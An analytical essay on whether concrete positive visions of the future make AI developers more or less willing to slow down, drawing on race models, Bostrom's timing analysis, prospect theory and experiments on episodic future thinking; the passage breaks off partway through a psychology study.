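# Do concrete positive futures change how technologists weigh speed against risk?

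## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some of the people who do this work think that AI may kill everyone, yet they continue to build it. Several organisations and essayists who worry about AI have suggested that part of the trouble is that builders know what they fear but have only a vague idea of what they want. The proposed remedy is a positive vision, a description of a desirable future detailed enough that a reader can picture it and argue about it, as a client can with an architect's drawings of a house. Such a vision might make builders more willing to go slower, leave them unmoved, or make them hurry.

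The puzzle became public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two of his colleagues backed parts of the charge while keeping their jobs. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ten months earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had announced that he was joining Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future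 and wrote that its benefits did not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence.

Neither man says he wants AI sooner. Hubinger works on safety, and Carlsmith joined to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But Carlsmith lists faster timelines among the harms Anthropic does at the margin, and thinks the good it can do outweighs these harms. So the person who expects a real chance of disaster and works to bring it nearer is partly a composite of individuals who fear disaster and the companies that employ them, which are responsible for much of the haste.

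### Why people who fear AI go on building it

Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". This is the reasoning behind fatalistic acceleration, which means building a risky technology fast because one believes that others will build it anyway and that one's own restraint would change nothing. A shopper reasons the same way when she takes the last pasta from the shelf before a storm because she thinks it will be gone by noon anyway.

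The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, has made the fullest case for inevitability. Drago quotes it at length in *Technocalvinism* to rebut it. Mechanize argues that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, and that isolated civilisations arrived at the same ones. It says societies can hold back a technology that has substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that gives its owners an overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons, and it puts AI in the second group. Drago answers that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts, and that governments and investors paid for renewable energy long before it could compete with coal. These cases weaken the claim that technology follows one fixed order. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that societies cannot hold back a technology that gives its owners an overwhelming advantage,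 since neither carts nor solar panels gave their first owners one. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) regard prominent debates about AI's future as largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes. If they are right, more facts about chips and budgets will not settle these debates.

The argument also has a gap that bears directly on speed. Even if AI is certain to arrive, it does not follow that anyone should hurry it along, since a person who thinks her efforts make no difference has as much reason to do something else. Getting from "it will come" to "let us build it faster" requires a further premise, that sooner is better. Mechanize supplies that premise by claiming that the automated world will be very good, so a bright picture of the future is part of its case for haste. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, separates this claim from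 the essay's claim that technology determines how societies turn out, and objects that the essay gives the claim about a very good future only a paragraph and a half and no evidence.

Fear of a worse rival looks similar but works quite differently, because someone with this fear thinks her own conduct matters a great deal. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as racing to be first because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Carlsmith compares the AI landscape with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the one without it.

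Other people are impatient for the benefits. Their argument rests on the cost of delay, which is whatever people lose while a benefit is postponed: when a bridge opens a year late, drivers take detours for another year. With AI, the loss people usually cite is death. *Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf and Florence, says that more than 50 million people a year die against their will, and calls for medicine to reach the point of curing everything "as fast as possible". Anyone who accepts that figure and believes AI would supply the cures will count each year of waiting as tens of millions of lives lost. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* says that every AI company contains both camps: some employees would rather do other work but think AI will kill everyone without them, while others want only this work because they think AI will save everyone through them.

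Career and money also matter. Coxon left four months into the job, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly added half a billion more. Carlsmith admits that staff who hold shares may lose a lot of money by deciding in favour of safety. He has chosen to accept the shares for now, citing donations, security and family among his reasons. In the discussion under his essay, an Anthropic employee says that the value of the shares barely enters his thinking. Another reader replies that people do not notice everything that influences them. That caution applies to all of the reasons above, since they are self-reported. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, suspects that Mechanize's determinism is a clever justification for something its founders wanted to do anyway.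 Where that is true, changing the belief would not reduce the haste.

A positive vision would affect some of these motives more than others. It could plausibly weaken fatalism if it showed a believable way for people to choose one future over another, rather than only describing the result. It could calm the fear of rivals only if it also included some way of holding them back. Otherwise, it may make winning seem more valuable. It probably affects impatience most, and probably increases it, unless readers come to see that the benefits will still be available later or that safer systems could deliver many of them. It is hard to see how it would affect the financial motive.

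### The hypothesis and its opposite

The Foresight Institute, which supports work on emerging technologies, is one of two non-profit organisations that have done most to promote positive visions of AI. It runs a programme called Existential Hope, named in response to "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. The institute's *Existential Hope* says the programme aims to "empower coordination towards flourishing futures", and its *2023 Existential Hope Day* gives the reason that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine". In *Existential Hope Day 2023*, Duettmann and Erkers (2023) asked participants in that workshop why such visions had been sidelined and how they can inspire action. The institute says on its podcast page that it collects hopeful scenarios so that more people will commit to bringing about a better future.

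In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies, offered $100,000 in prizes for detailed imagined worlds in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) has turned out well. The institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* argues that people need to know what they are aiming for if they are to steer a technology. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* calls hopeful stories a "compass and catalyst". Rudolf and Florence want "a target of what to aim for", and add that gloom can be self-fulfilling. For example, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting AI catastrophe, with getting him interested in AGI.

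These statements are about steering, coordination and commitment. They include no promise that builders will go slower, and a company can change direction without slowing down. The claim about speed depends on a further assumption, roughly that people who can picture a future worth having will take more care not to lose it. The Future of Life Institute does offer some evidence that imagining futures has practical results, since several of its policy projects began at a worldbuilding event in 2019. But this evidence only concerns how people who already wanted policy came up with ideas for it.

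The opposite hypothesis is that positive pictures of the future do harm, by making people either hasty or complacent. They may become hasty because the better the future looks, the harder it is to wait. Rudolf and Florence seem to feel this pull in a single essay, where they urge great caution about letting AI systems improve themselves but also want the cures at top speed. People may become complacent because they feel less need to work for a good outcome once they have enjoyed imagining it. A futures consultant who wrote about his workshops for The Good Men Project faced a related objection when a participant accused him of "toxic positivity", the pressure to stay cheerful whatever the circumstances. He answered that good foresight work is brutally honest about present conditions, and that the positive image is meant to give people room to act.

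Either version would be a backfire, an effect opposite to the one intended. With AI, backfire means less effort on safety or more haste.

### From a picture to a decision

For a vision to make a builder of AI go slower, all of the following have to happen:

1. She sees it.
2. She believes that it could come about.
3. She thinks that it depends on what she and others do.
4. It changes her view of how fast to go.
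5. It changes what she does.

Losses add up along such a chain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the people who reach each step get through it. Of a thousand engineers who might have come across the vision, about thirty would end up acting differently, and some of them might be going faster.

Seeing is the easiest step to count. Foresight Institute's newsletter *Existential Hope* has over 17,000 subscribers. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios. A subscription and a view are very different, but Coxon's warning clearly reached more people.

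Belief is harder to win. Vividness is how easily people can picture a future, and credibility is how far they believe it could happen. A vision can have either without the other. A ticket-holder can easily picture the villa a lottery win would buy but has little reason to expect it, while a two percent pay rise is easy to believe in but gives people little to picture. The worldbuilding contest ran into the problem of credibility at once. Its rules set the scene in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI, with no major wars and an uneasy balance between the United States, the European Union and China. One reader of the announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and concluded that no story that obeyed the rules could be plausible. One of the people responsible for the rules replied that they had wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting,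 and that a very fast transition was not guaranteed. Only a few forum users took part in this exchange, but it suggests a problem peculiar to expert audiences, which is that the details that help newcomers picture 2045 also give specialists more to doubt.

A person can also believe in a good future but think it will arrive by itself, and so see no role for herself in bringing it about. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifesto-style texts by people who stress extinction, accelerationists, and scholars who stress present harms, looking among other things at how much control each group thinks humans have. Rudolf and Florence quote a leading accelerationist who says, in effect, that nobody can stop the acceleration, so people might as well embrace it.

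As for the last step, Carlsmith's case suggests that opinions about speed don't settle conduct. He believes that developing superintelligence now would be too dangerous, and he supports the right kind of global prohibition until people understand how to do it safely. He still took the job, for reasons he sets out at length. Even if a vision persuaded other researchers to share his view of speed, they might also stay in their jobs.

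### Fantasy, expectation and the other terms

Psychologists distinguish positive fantasies from expectations. A positive fantasy is the enjoyment of an idealised future in the mind, whether or not the person thinks it likely. An expectation is a judgement of how likely a future is, based on past experience. Suppose a woman wants to run a ten-kilometre race. She has a positive fantasy when she enjoys imagining herself crossing the line while her friends cheer. If she has finished two such races before and judges that she will probably finish this one, that judgement is an expectation. Either can occur without the other. For example, a first-time runner may enjoy imagining the finish while doubting that she will reach it. The difference matters for AI because a well-written vision of the future can enrich the fantasy without changing the expectation, and the two may affect effort differently.

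The word "optimist" is similarly ambiguous. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called himself both a "true technology optimist" and "deeply afraid". He used the first phrase mainly to mean that he believed people can build AGI and that it may come soon. He was also hopeful about controlling it, but said that success was not certain.

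The experiments on imagination and motivation use several more terms. The table keeps to the same runner where it can.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental contrasting | Picturing a wished-for future and then the present obstacle that stands in its way | She pictures the finish line, then the wet evenings on which she skips training |
| Hope | Wanting an outcome while seeing routes to it and believing one can take them; some studies measure only the feeling | She wants to finish, has a training plan and trusts herself to follow it |
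| Episodic future thinking | Imagining a specific event in one's own future in detail | She imagines race morning: the cold car park, her sister with the coffee |
| Delay discounting | Valuing a reward less the longer one must wait for it | She takes £50 today over £60 in a month |
| Utopian thinking | Imagining an ideal or much better society | She imagines a city without cars, where children walk to school alone |

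### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance. They might toss a coin for each of 400 engineers, give one group a positive vision to read and the other a text about office furniture, and then ask everyone how fast AI development should go. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the reading, so a difference too large for luck must come from the vision. This is the best available method for showing cause, but the experiments are often far removed from real decisions. The participants are often students, researchers usually measure the effect within minutes, and the answers have no consequences for the people giving them.

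A correlation shows that two things go together, but not why. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon in public, wrote that concern rises with seniority among employees of AI developers. Seniority may bring knowledge that alarms people, or people who worry about AI may have joined the field earlier and so had longer to rise. The cause would be just as unclear if a survey found that hopeful researchers favoured a slower pace, since working on safety might have made them hopeful.

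Unlike the other two, historical cases involve real decisions by people with careers and rivals. One scientist who saw a better future and stopped is enough to refute the claim that nobody would, but a single case cannot show how common that is or what the same scientist would have done without the vision. Chroniclers also tend to record dramatic exits. Coxon's resignation made the news, while most of the colleagues who read his post and went back to work got no coverage.

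## How a better expected future enters a decision about speed

Suppose an AI developer can launch a powerful system today or in a year. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer but delays the benefits for everybody by a year. A positive vision raises the value she puts on success. Simple arithmetic shows that having more to lose should make her more careful only under certain conditions.

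### One builder deciding alone

The choice depends on five quantities:

- V is the value of the good outcome if she reaches it by building now.
- s is the value of one more year of the present.
- m is the share of V that she loses per year of delay.
- p0 is the chance of disaster if she builds now.
- p1 is the chance of disaster if she builds a year later.

Disaster counts as zero. If she builds now, she can expect (1 − p0)V. If she waits, she gets another year of the present, worth s, and then a chance of 1 − p1 of reaching an outcome that has shrunk to (1 − m)V. Waiting is better when

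s + (1 − p1)(1 − m)V > (1 − p0)V.

Dividing by V and rearranging gives

p0 − p1 > m(1 − p1) − s/V.

The left side is the safety gained by waiting a year. On the right, m(1 − p1) is the loss from delay, which counts only if no disaster happens, and s/V is the value of an extra year of the present as a fraction of the value of the better future.

If m = 1%, p0 = 20% and p1 = 19.5%, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk and costs about 0.8 percent of V. If the good outcome is worth 200 years of present life, s/V is 0.005 and the right side is about 0.3 percent, which is less than the risk removed, so she waits. Suppose she then reads a vision that convinces her the outcome is worth 2,000 such years. s/V falls to 0.0005, the right side rises to about 0.76 percent, and she builds now. She is no less worried about disaster than before, but an extra year of ordinary life now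 matters much less to her relative to the good outcome. She switches from waiting to building when V passes roughly 330 years.

In this model, a larger V alone can never turn a decision to build into a decision to wait, because V appears only in s/V, a reason for waiting that shrinks as V grows. But a larger V can't always make her build. If waiting a year removed a full percentage point of risk, the safety gain would exceed the cost of delay, and she would wait however good the future looked.

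A brighter future can be a reason to delay when the builder would lose something by waiting that does not grow with V, such as her job. Suppose the year does remove a full point of risk, but by waiting she would lose a career she values at two years of present life. Waiting gains her 0.19 percent of V plus the extra year. If V is 200 years, the gain is about 1.4 years, so she keeps the career. If V is 2,000 years, the gain is 4.8 years, so she gives it up. This supports the hope that positive visions will make builders careful, provided that waiting already reduces risk enough to justify the delay.

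The model assumes that she knows the probabilities, cares only about averages and has only two dates to choose from. Its answers also depend on fractions of a percentage point of risk, which nobody can estimate. So the model can help show whether a belief favors launching AI sooner or later, but it can't determine when anyone should launch it.

### Whose future counts

The size of m depends on whose future the builder has in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out both main answers, more than twenty years apart.

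In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculates that cutting the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of the surrounding galaxies by over 10 million years. By his most conservative estimate, every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would forgo only a tiny fraction of the total. In the worked model, his calculation corresponds to an m of about one billionth. Almost any gain in safety then justifies waiting, and a builder who thinks the future more valuable has more reason to protect it. The argument assumes that possible people count as much as existing ones, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived.

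As Bostrom already noted in that paper, the answer changes if only people now alive matter, because they have to survive until the good future comes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it cures ageing. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

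That calculation offers only a choice between now and never. When Bostrom lets people wait for AI to become safer, some delay often pays. Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then about eight months, or 2.6 years if people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also show what happens when life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, as well as longer. These are some of the cases, all with the 3 percent discount:

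| Risk if launched now | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Best delay if life is only longer | Best delay if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.6 years | None |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | None | Never launch | None |
| 50% | 10% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 95% | 10% | 17.4 years | 12.8 years |

The better future shortens every delay in the table. The change is most striking in the third row, where launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk can't be reduced. There, the decision-maker goes from never launching to launching at once. In the first row, the decision-maker again waits about a year if people value each extra year less the more years they already have.

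The effect also levels off. Bostrom points out that making the future 1,000 or 10,000 times better than the present would change the decision little more than a smaller improvement would. Once the present hardly counts by comparison, the decision depends on the chance of reaching the future at all, and so on how fast safety improves and how fast people die while they wait. If readers reason this way, a writer who makes an already very good future sound even better should have little further effect on the speed they favour.

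Good news about life before superintelligence would lengthen the wait. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see the launch. In the worked model, such news raises s and lowers m. A positive vision therefore makes waiting more attractive if it shows how good the decades before superintelligence could be, and raises V if it describes life afterward.

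Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most about safety just after they have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and a commenter defending the paper in its online discussion adds that counting only existing people is one part of a fuller view, not the correct stance. These replies answer the charge that the paper recommends haste, but some builders may still apply its reasoning to their own lives.

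An earlier model supports that worry. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. So the same good future could strengthen the case for speed if a writer focuses on the reader's own long life, or the case for care if the writer focuses on her distant descendants.

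### A rival who may build anyway

So far the builder has controlled the date. Now suppose that a rival builds this year with probability q, whatever she does. If the rival builds, her waiting achieves nothing, because the world faces the risk p0 anyway. It also costs her a share c of V, since the rival now leads. If the rival holds off, she gets the full gain from waiting. So she should wait when

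(1 − q)[p0 − p1 − m(1 − p1) + s/V] > qc.

In the earlier case where she chose to wait, with s/V = 0.005, the bracket equals 0.00195 if c is 0.001. If she thinks the rival is as likely to build as not (q = 50 percent), the expected gain from waiting is 0.00098 and the expected loss is 0.0005, so she waits. If she puts q at 90 percent, the gain falls to about 0.0002 and the loss rises to 0.0009, so she builds, even though her view of the future and of the danger is the same. She switches when q reaches about 66 percent. Surveys would be needed to show how close AI researchers' estimates are to that figure.

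A vision will therefore encourage restraint mainly if it changes beliefs about q or about what waiting achieves. It might describe an agreement that rivals would keep, or research that an extra year would make possible. Praising the future itself changes neither belief, and it makes the bracket smaller by reducing s/V.

The formula assumes that a company's own choice doesn't affect q. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company that speeds up because it puts q at 90 percent helps make that estimate true. Two companies that face the numbers above and watch each other could end up both waiting or both building, because each will wait if it puts the chance of the other building below 66 percent and build if it puts the chance higher.

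Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses a choice of this kind. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a still better one, and so on. In the paper's game, a player who starts this process gains 1, but the process does some expected damage to both players. Suppose two processes do twice the damage of one. If one does damage of 0.75, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, they end up at −0.5 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. At damage of 0.25, both start and are better off than if neither had. At 1.5, neither has any reason to start.

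The incentives change if running one process is as dangerous as running two, perhaps because such processes either always end humanity or never do. With damage of 1.5, a player alone would never start, but once the other player has started, joining in adds no danger. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. A single candle may burn down the whole house, so a tenant who expects her neighbour to light candles might as well enjoy some herself. He suspects that people could end up in this absurd position through habit, having always lit small candles and not adjusted when only large ones were on sale.

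The tenants' reasoning is very close to fatalistic acceleration, and a shared picture of a better path could help them. If each comes to expect the other to leave the candles alone, neither wants to light one. In the prisoner's dilemma the same picture would not help, because each player would still gain by starting while the other held back, so the players need enforcement or different rewards. Conitzer measures damage relative to the benefit of starting. A vision that doubles the benefit without making disaster seem worse would therefore halve the relative damage from 1.5 to 0.75, and the tenants would then light candles whatever their neighbours did.

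### What the size of the prize does in a race

In formal models of the AI race, teams' choices depend mostly on how much better it is to win than to lose, and often not on how good the future would be overall. In the earliest such model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete, and chance determines each team's capability. Each team chooses how much care to take, from none to complete safety. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that all goes well equals the winner's level of care.

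The model's most useful quantity here is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from zero, where a team does not care who succeeds, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Taking slightly less care makes a team more likely to win, which is worth more to it when enmity is higher, but also makes disaster more likely if it wins. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, balancing these effects gives a level of care equal to the spread of capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at complete safety.

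With two teams, a capability spread of 1 and full enmity, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Halving enmity cuts that chance to zero. With five teams, the same change lowers it from 80 to 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A positive vision that rivals share could be one such aim, but a vision in which the winner alone shapes the world would raise enmity. The model assigns every success a value of 1, however good it is, so a generally brighter future doesn't change the chance of disaster. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome and that each team chooses its level of care only once.

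In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) reaches a similar result for companies that choose speed directly. In his model, three identical labs each gain by arriving early, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. Part of the value goes to whichever lab wins commercial leadership, and the rest goes to every lab regardless of who wins. Using illustrative numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he finds that racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a single binding rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

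Under Gan's equations, multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change the racing labs' speed, because their decision depends only on the winner's share of the total. Halving that share would lengthen the race to about 29 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. So a promise that everyone will prosper, whoever builds the AI, should do more for restraint than a promise that the prosperity will be immense. Restraint also depends on whether more time lets labs learn about safety. When Gan removes that learning from the model, neither the racing labs nor the labs under a common rule slow down at all.

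Companies may even race towards something they expect to be bad. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, where a catastrophe that would strike both rivals does not affect either one's choice. Firms or countries in this position would hurry whether their picture of the future was hopeful or gloomy.

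Persuading most builders may not be enough either. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals who value winning differently. They all end up at the same level of dangerous activity, and only the most reckless rival determines which levels can last. If that is right, a vision that persuades every cautious engineer but not the most reckless competitor leaves the pace unchanged. Polborn also finds that adding competitors reduces recklessness, whereas in his model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, more firms make the race riskier, so the effect depends on a model's assumptions about the contest.

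The most hopeful result comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two profit-seeking firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm that gets ahead of safety exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, restraint is stable and racing by both firms is not. In between, either pattern can last, and both firms would be better off with restraint. In this middle range, a believable account of mutual restraint could plausibly make a difference, since restraint is already in both firms' interests and each mainly needs to expect it of the other.

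Slowing down alone need not be ruinous in this middle range. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows to the pace of safety research until its rival, which races throughout, catches up, and then races again. The leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less value than if it had raced from the start, so it still prefers to race. Greater patience and faster safety research both widen the range in which restraint lasts, while hidden progress narrows it, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and cannot respond to a rival's later move.

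The models also differ on what a single company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safer and slower development. In Gan's main case, rivals do not respond to a small slowdown by one lab and respond only partly to a large one. A vision that inspires one company to hold back would therefore do much less than one that helps several companies agree to do so, though it might still do some good.

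### Gambling to escape a loss

The players in these race models weigh outcomes by their probabilities, but real people also care whether an outcome feels like a gain or a loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published prospect theory in 1979, asked students to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. Four in five took the certain sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent chose an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, which is often what they have or expect to have. Losses weigh roughly twice as much as equal gains, and people facing a large and likely loss tend to take risks to avoid it.

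A builder who thinks that a reckless rival is about to win may feel that she is already losing. Suppose she treats the rival's victory as a certain loss of 60 points, and thinks that racing offers an even chance of losing nothing or losing 120. The average loss is the same, but prospect theory predicts that she will race. Now suppose somebody persuades her that the outcome she dreaded is tolerable, and she starts measuring gains and losses from it. The outcomes and probabilities are the same, but she now sees racing as an even chance of gaining or losing 60, which most people would refuse. This is the psychological case for showing builders an acceptable path that doesn't require them to win.

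Prospect theory also suggests how a vision could backfire. If a reader comes to see a world without disease or poverty as what she is owed, every slower and more ordinary path will feel like a loss, and she may gamble to avoid it. A modest picture of a tolerable route might then leave her less reckless than a dazzling picture of the destination would. The students were choosing between imaginary sums of money, though, which is very different from making a decision about superintelligence. The theory also doesn't specify which reference point a reader will adopt, so it cannot predict whether a given vision will make her more or less cautious.

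## Experiments on imagining one's own future

The decision models treat the value of a good future as a number that a vision can raise. Psychologists have run experiments in which people picture good events in their own futures, which is closer to what a reader of a vision does. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments people became more patient, while in others they had less energy to pursue what they had pictured. There are problems with inferring from either result that visions will slow AI down, even though patient people wait and people with less energy get less done.

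### Less money now or more money later

Psychologists measure patience with a delay-discounting task, a series of choices such as €20 today or €35 in 45 days. A common formula puts today's value of a delayed reward at

A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the number of days and k is the person's own rate of discounting. Someone with a k of 0.02 values the €35 at about €18, so she takes the €20. If her k fell to 0.01, the same €35 would be worth about €24 to her, and she would wait.

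Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, reduced people's discounting of delayed rewards by reminding them of their own plans. Before a brain scan, they interviewed participants about events planned for the days when the rewards would arrive. As Bar (2010) describes in *Wait for the Second Marshmallow?*, half of the choices then appeared on the screen with a reminder of the participant's own event for that day, such as a holiday or a wedding. The reminders reduced discounting more when people imagined the events more vividly. A second experiment gave the same result and ruled out the explanation that people were just paying more attention to dates.

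It is still unclear why imagining future events makes people more patient. It may let them feel in advance how good the reward will be, although an imagined wedding has little to do with a reward of €35. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, found in a test with 160 adults that the timing of the imagined events did not have to match the delays of the rewards. Drawing on several experiments, Kinley (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that simulating the reward may not be the best explanation. It does seem to matter that the events are in the future, since Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, found that recalling past events did not reliably make people more patient.

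There is good evidence that imagining their own future makes people more patient. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) found this effect in 44 teenagers, and the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports it in 20 of 24 experiments. The largest pooled analysis, *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2022), combined 48 articles with 3,882 participants. It found an average effect of g = 0.44, where g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread between individuals. At that size, the average person who imagined the future is more patient than about two thirds of those who did not. *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* (Ye and colleagues, 2022) pooled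 47 studies and found an average effect of 0.52.

The average hides large differences between experiments. Rösch and colleagues' analysis broke them down as follows:

| What varied | Effect on patience (g) |
|---|---|
| Imagined event was positive | 0.52 |
| Imagined event was neutral | 0.18 (may be chance) |
| Imagined event was negative | −0.18 (may be chance) |
| Event involved the later reward or its consequences | 0.71 |
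| Event could be anything in the future | 0.39 |
| Participants from impulsive groups, such as smokers | 0.60 |
| Other participants | 0.37 |

Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between positive events (0.64) and neutral or negative ones (−0.03). The evidence on unpleasant events is less settled than these figures suggest. *Imagining emotional events benefits future-oriented decisions* (2022) describes some recent work in which imagining unpleasant events also made people more patient. People who have spent ten years developing a technology are presumably not especially impulsive, so the lower figure in the last row is probably the better guide to them.

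Effects were also larger in experiments where participants imagined the future much more vividly than the comparison group did, although only about a third of the articles reported the ratings needed to check this. Rösch and colleagues suggest this is because vivid images stir stronger feelings and make an event seem closer and more likely to happen. If vividness does make events seem more likely, a well-written vision can seem more credible because of its detail, even if it gives the reader no new evidence that the future it describes could come about.

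These results might be inflated because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. When Rösch and colleagues corrected for this with one standard method, the effect fell to 0.30. Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants and go along with it, but this seems less of a worry because the effect was largest in the studies whose purpose was hardest to guess.

Researchers know much less about how long the patience lasts. Participants usually make their choices right after writing about the event. Brown and Stein (2022), in *Putting prospection into practice*, note that little research has followed people for longer in daily life, and they report mixed results. In the laboratory, smokers took fewer puffs after imagining their futures, and overweight people ate less. But in one study, a week of daily practice changed neither people's discounting nor how much they ate.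 In a 24-week trial, overweight adults at risk of diabetes became more patient about money than a comparison group but lost no more weight. An engineer who reads one essay about the future may well be no more patient three months later.

Even lasting patience might not slow an AI developer down. In the task, the patient choice is always to wait, because waiting pays more. A developer might reach the good future by launching now or later, and picturing that future gives her no reason to prefer either. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) reports that imagining an option makes people likelier to choose it, although it is unclear whether this also happens when people imagine other people's futures, as policymakers have to. If it does, a story about the years of testing before a successful launch might lead readers to favour delay, while a story that showed only the cured diseases might lead them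 to favour whichever option seemed to bring the cures soonest.

Being more patient can even favour launching sooner. In one of Bostrom's calculations for people now alive, the best launch date was earlier for those who valued all future years equally than for those who discounted later years. Most of what a successful launch would give them lies centuries ahead, so the more they care about distant years, the more they stand to lose by dying before the launch. Greater patience could therefore lead a builder to move faster if she is thinking of her own long life, but more slowly if she is thinking of distant generations.

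### Enjoying success in advance

In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) ran four experiments with American undergraduates to test whether people who fantasise about an idealised future have less energy to reach it.

In the first experiment, 164 women spent three minutes imagining themselves wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half of them then spent another three minutes imagining how good they looked and how much everyone admired them. The other half questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful, and one of them wrote about sore feet and a blister. Kappes and Oettingen measured energy by systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure as the heart beats, which rises when the body prepares for effort. It fell by 1.7 points among the women who kept fantasising and stayed about the same among those who questioned the shoes. Kappes and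 Oettingen call this effect rather small, and it was barely statistically significant.

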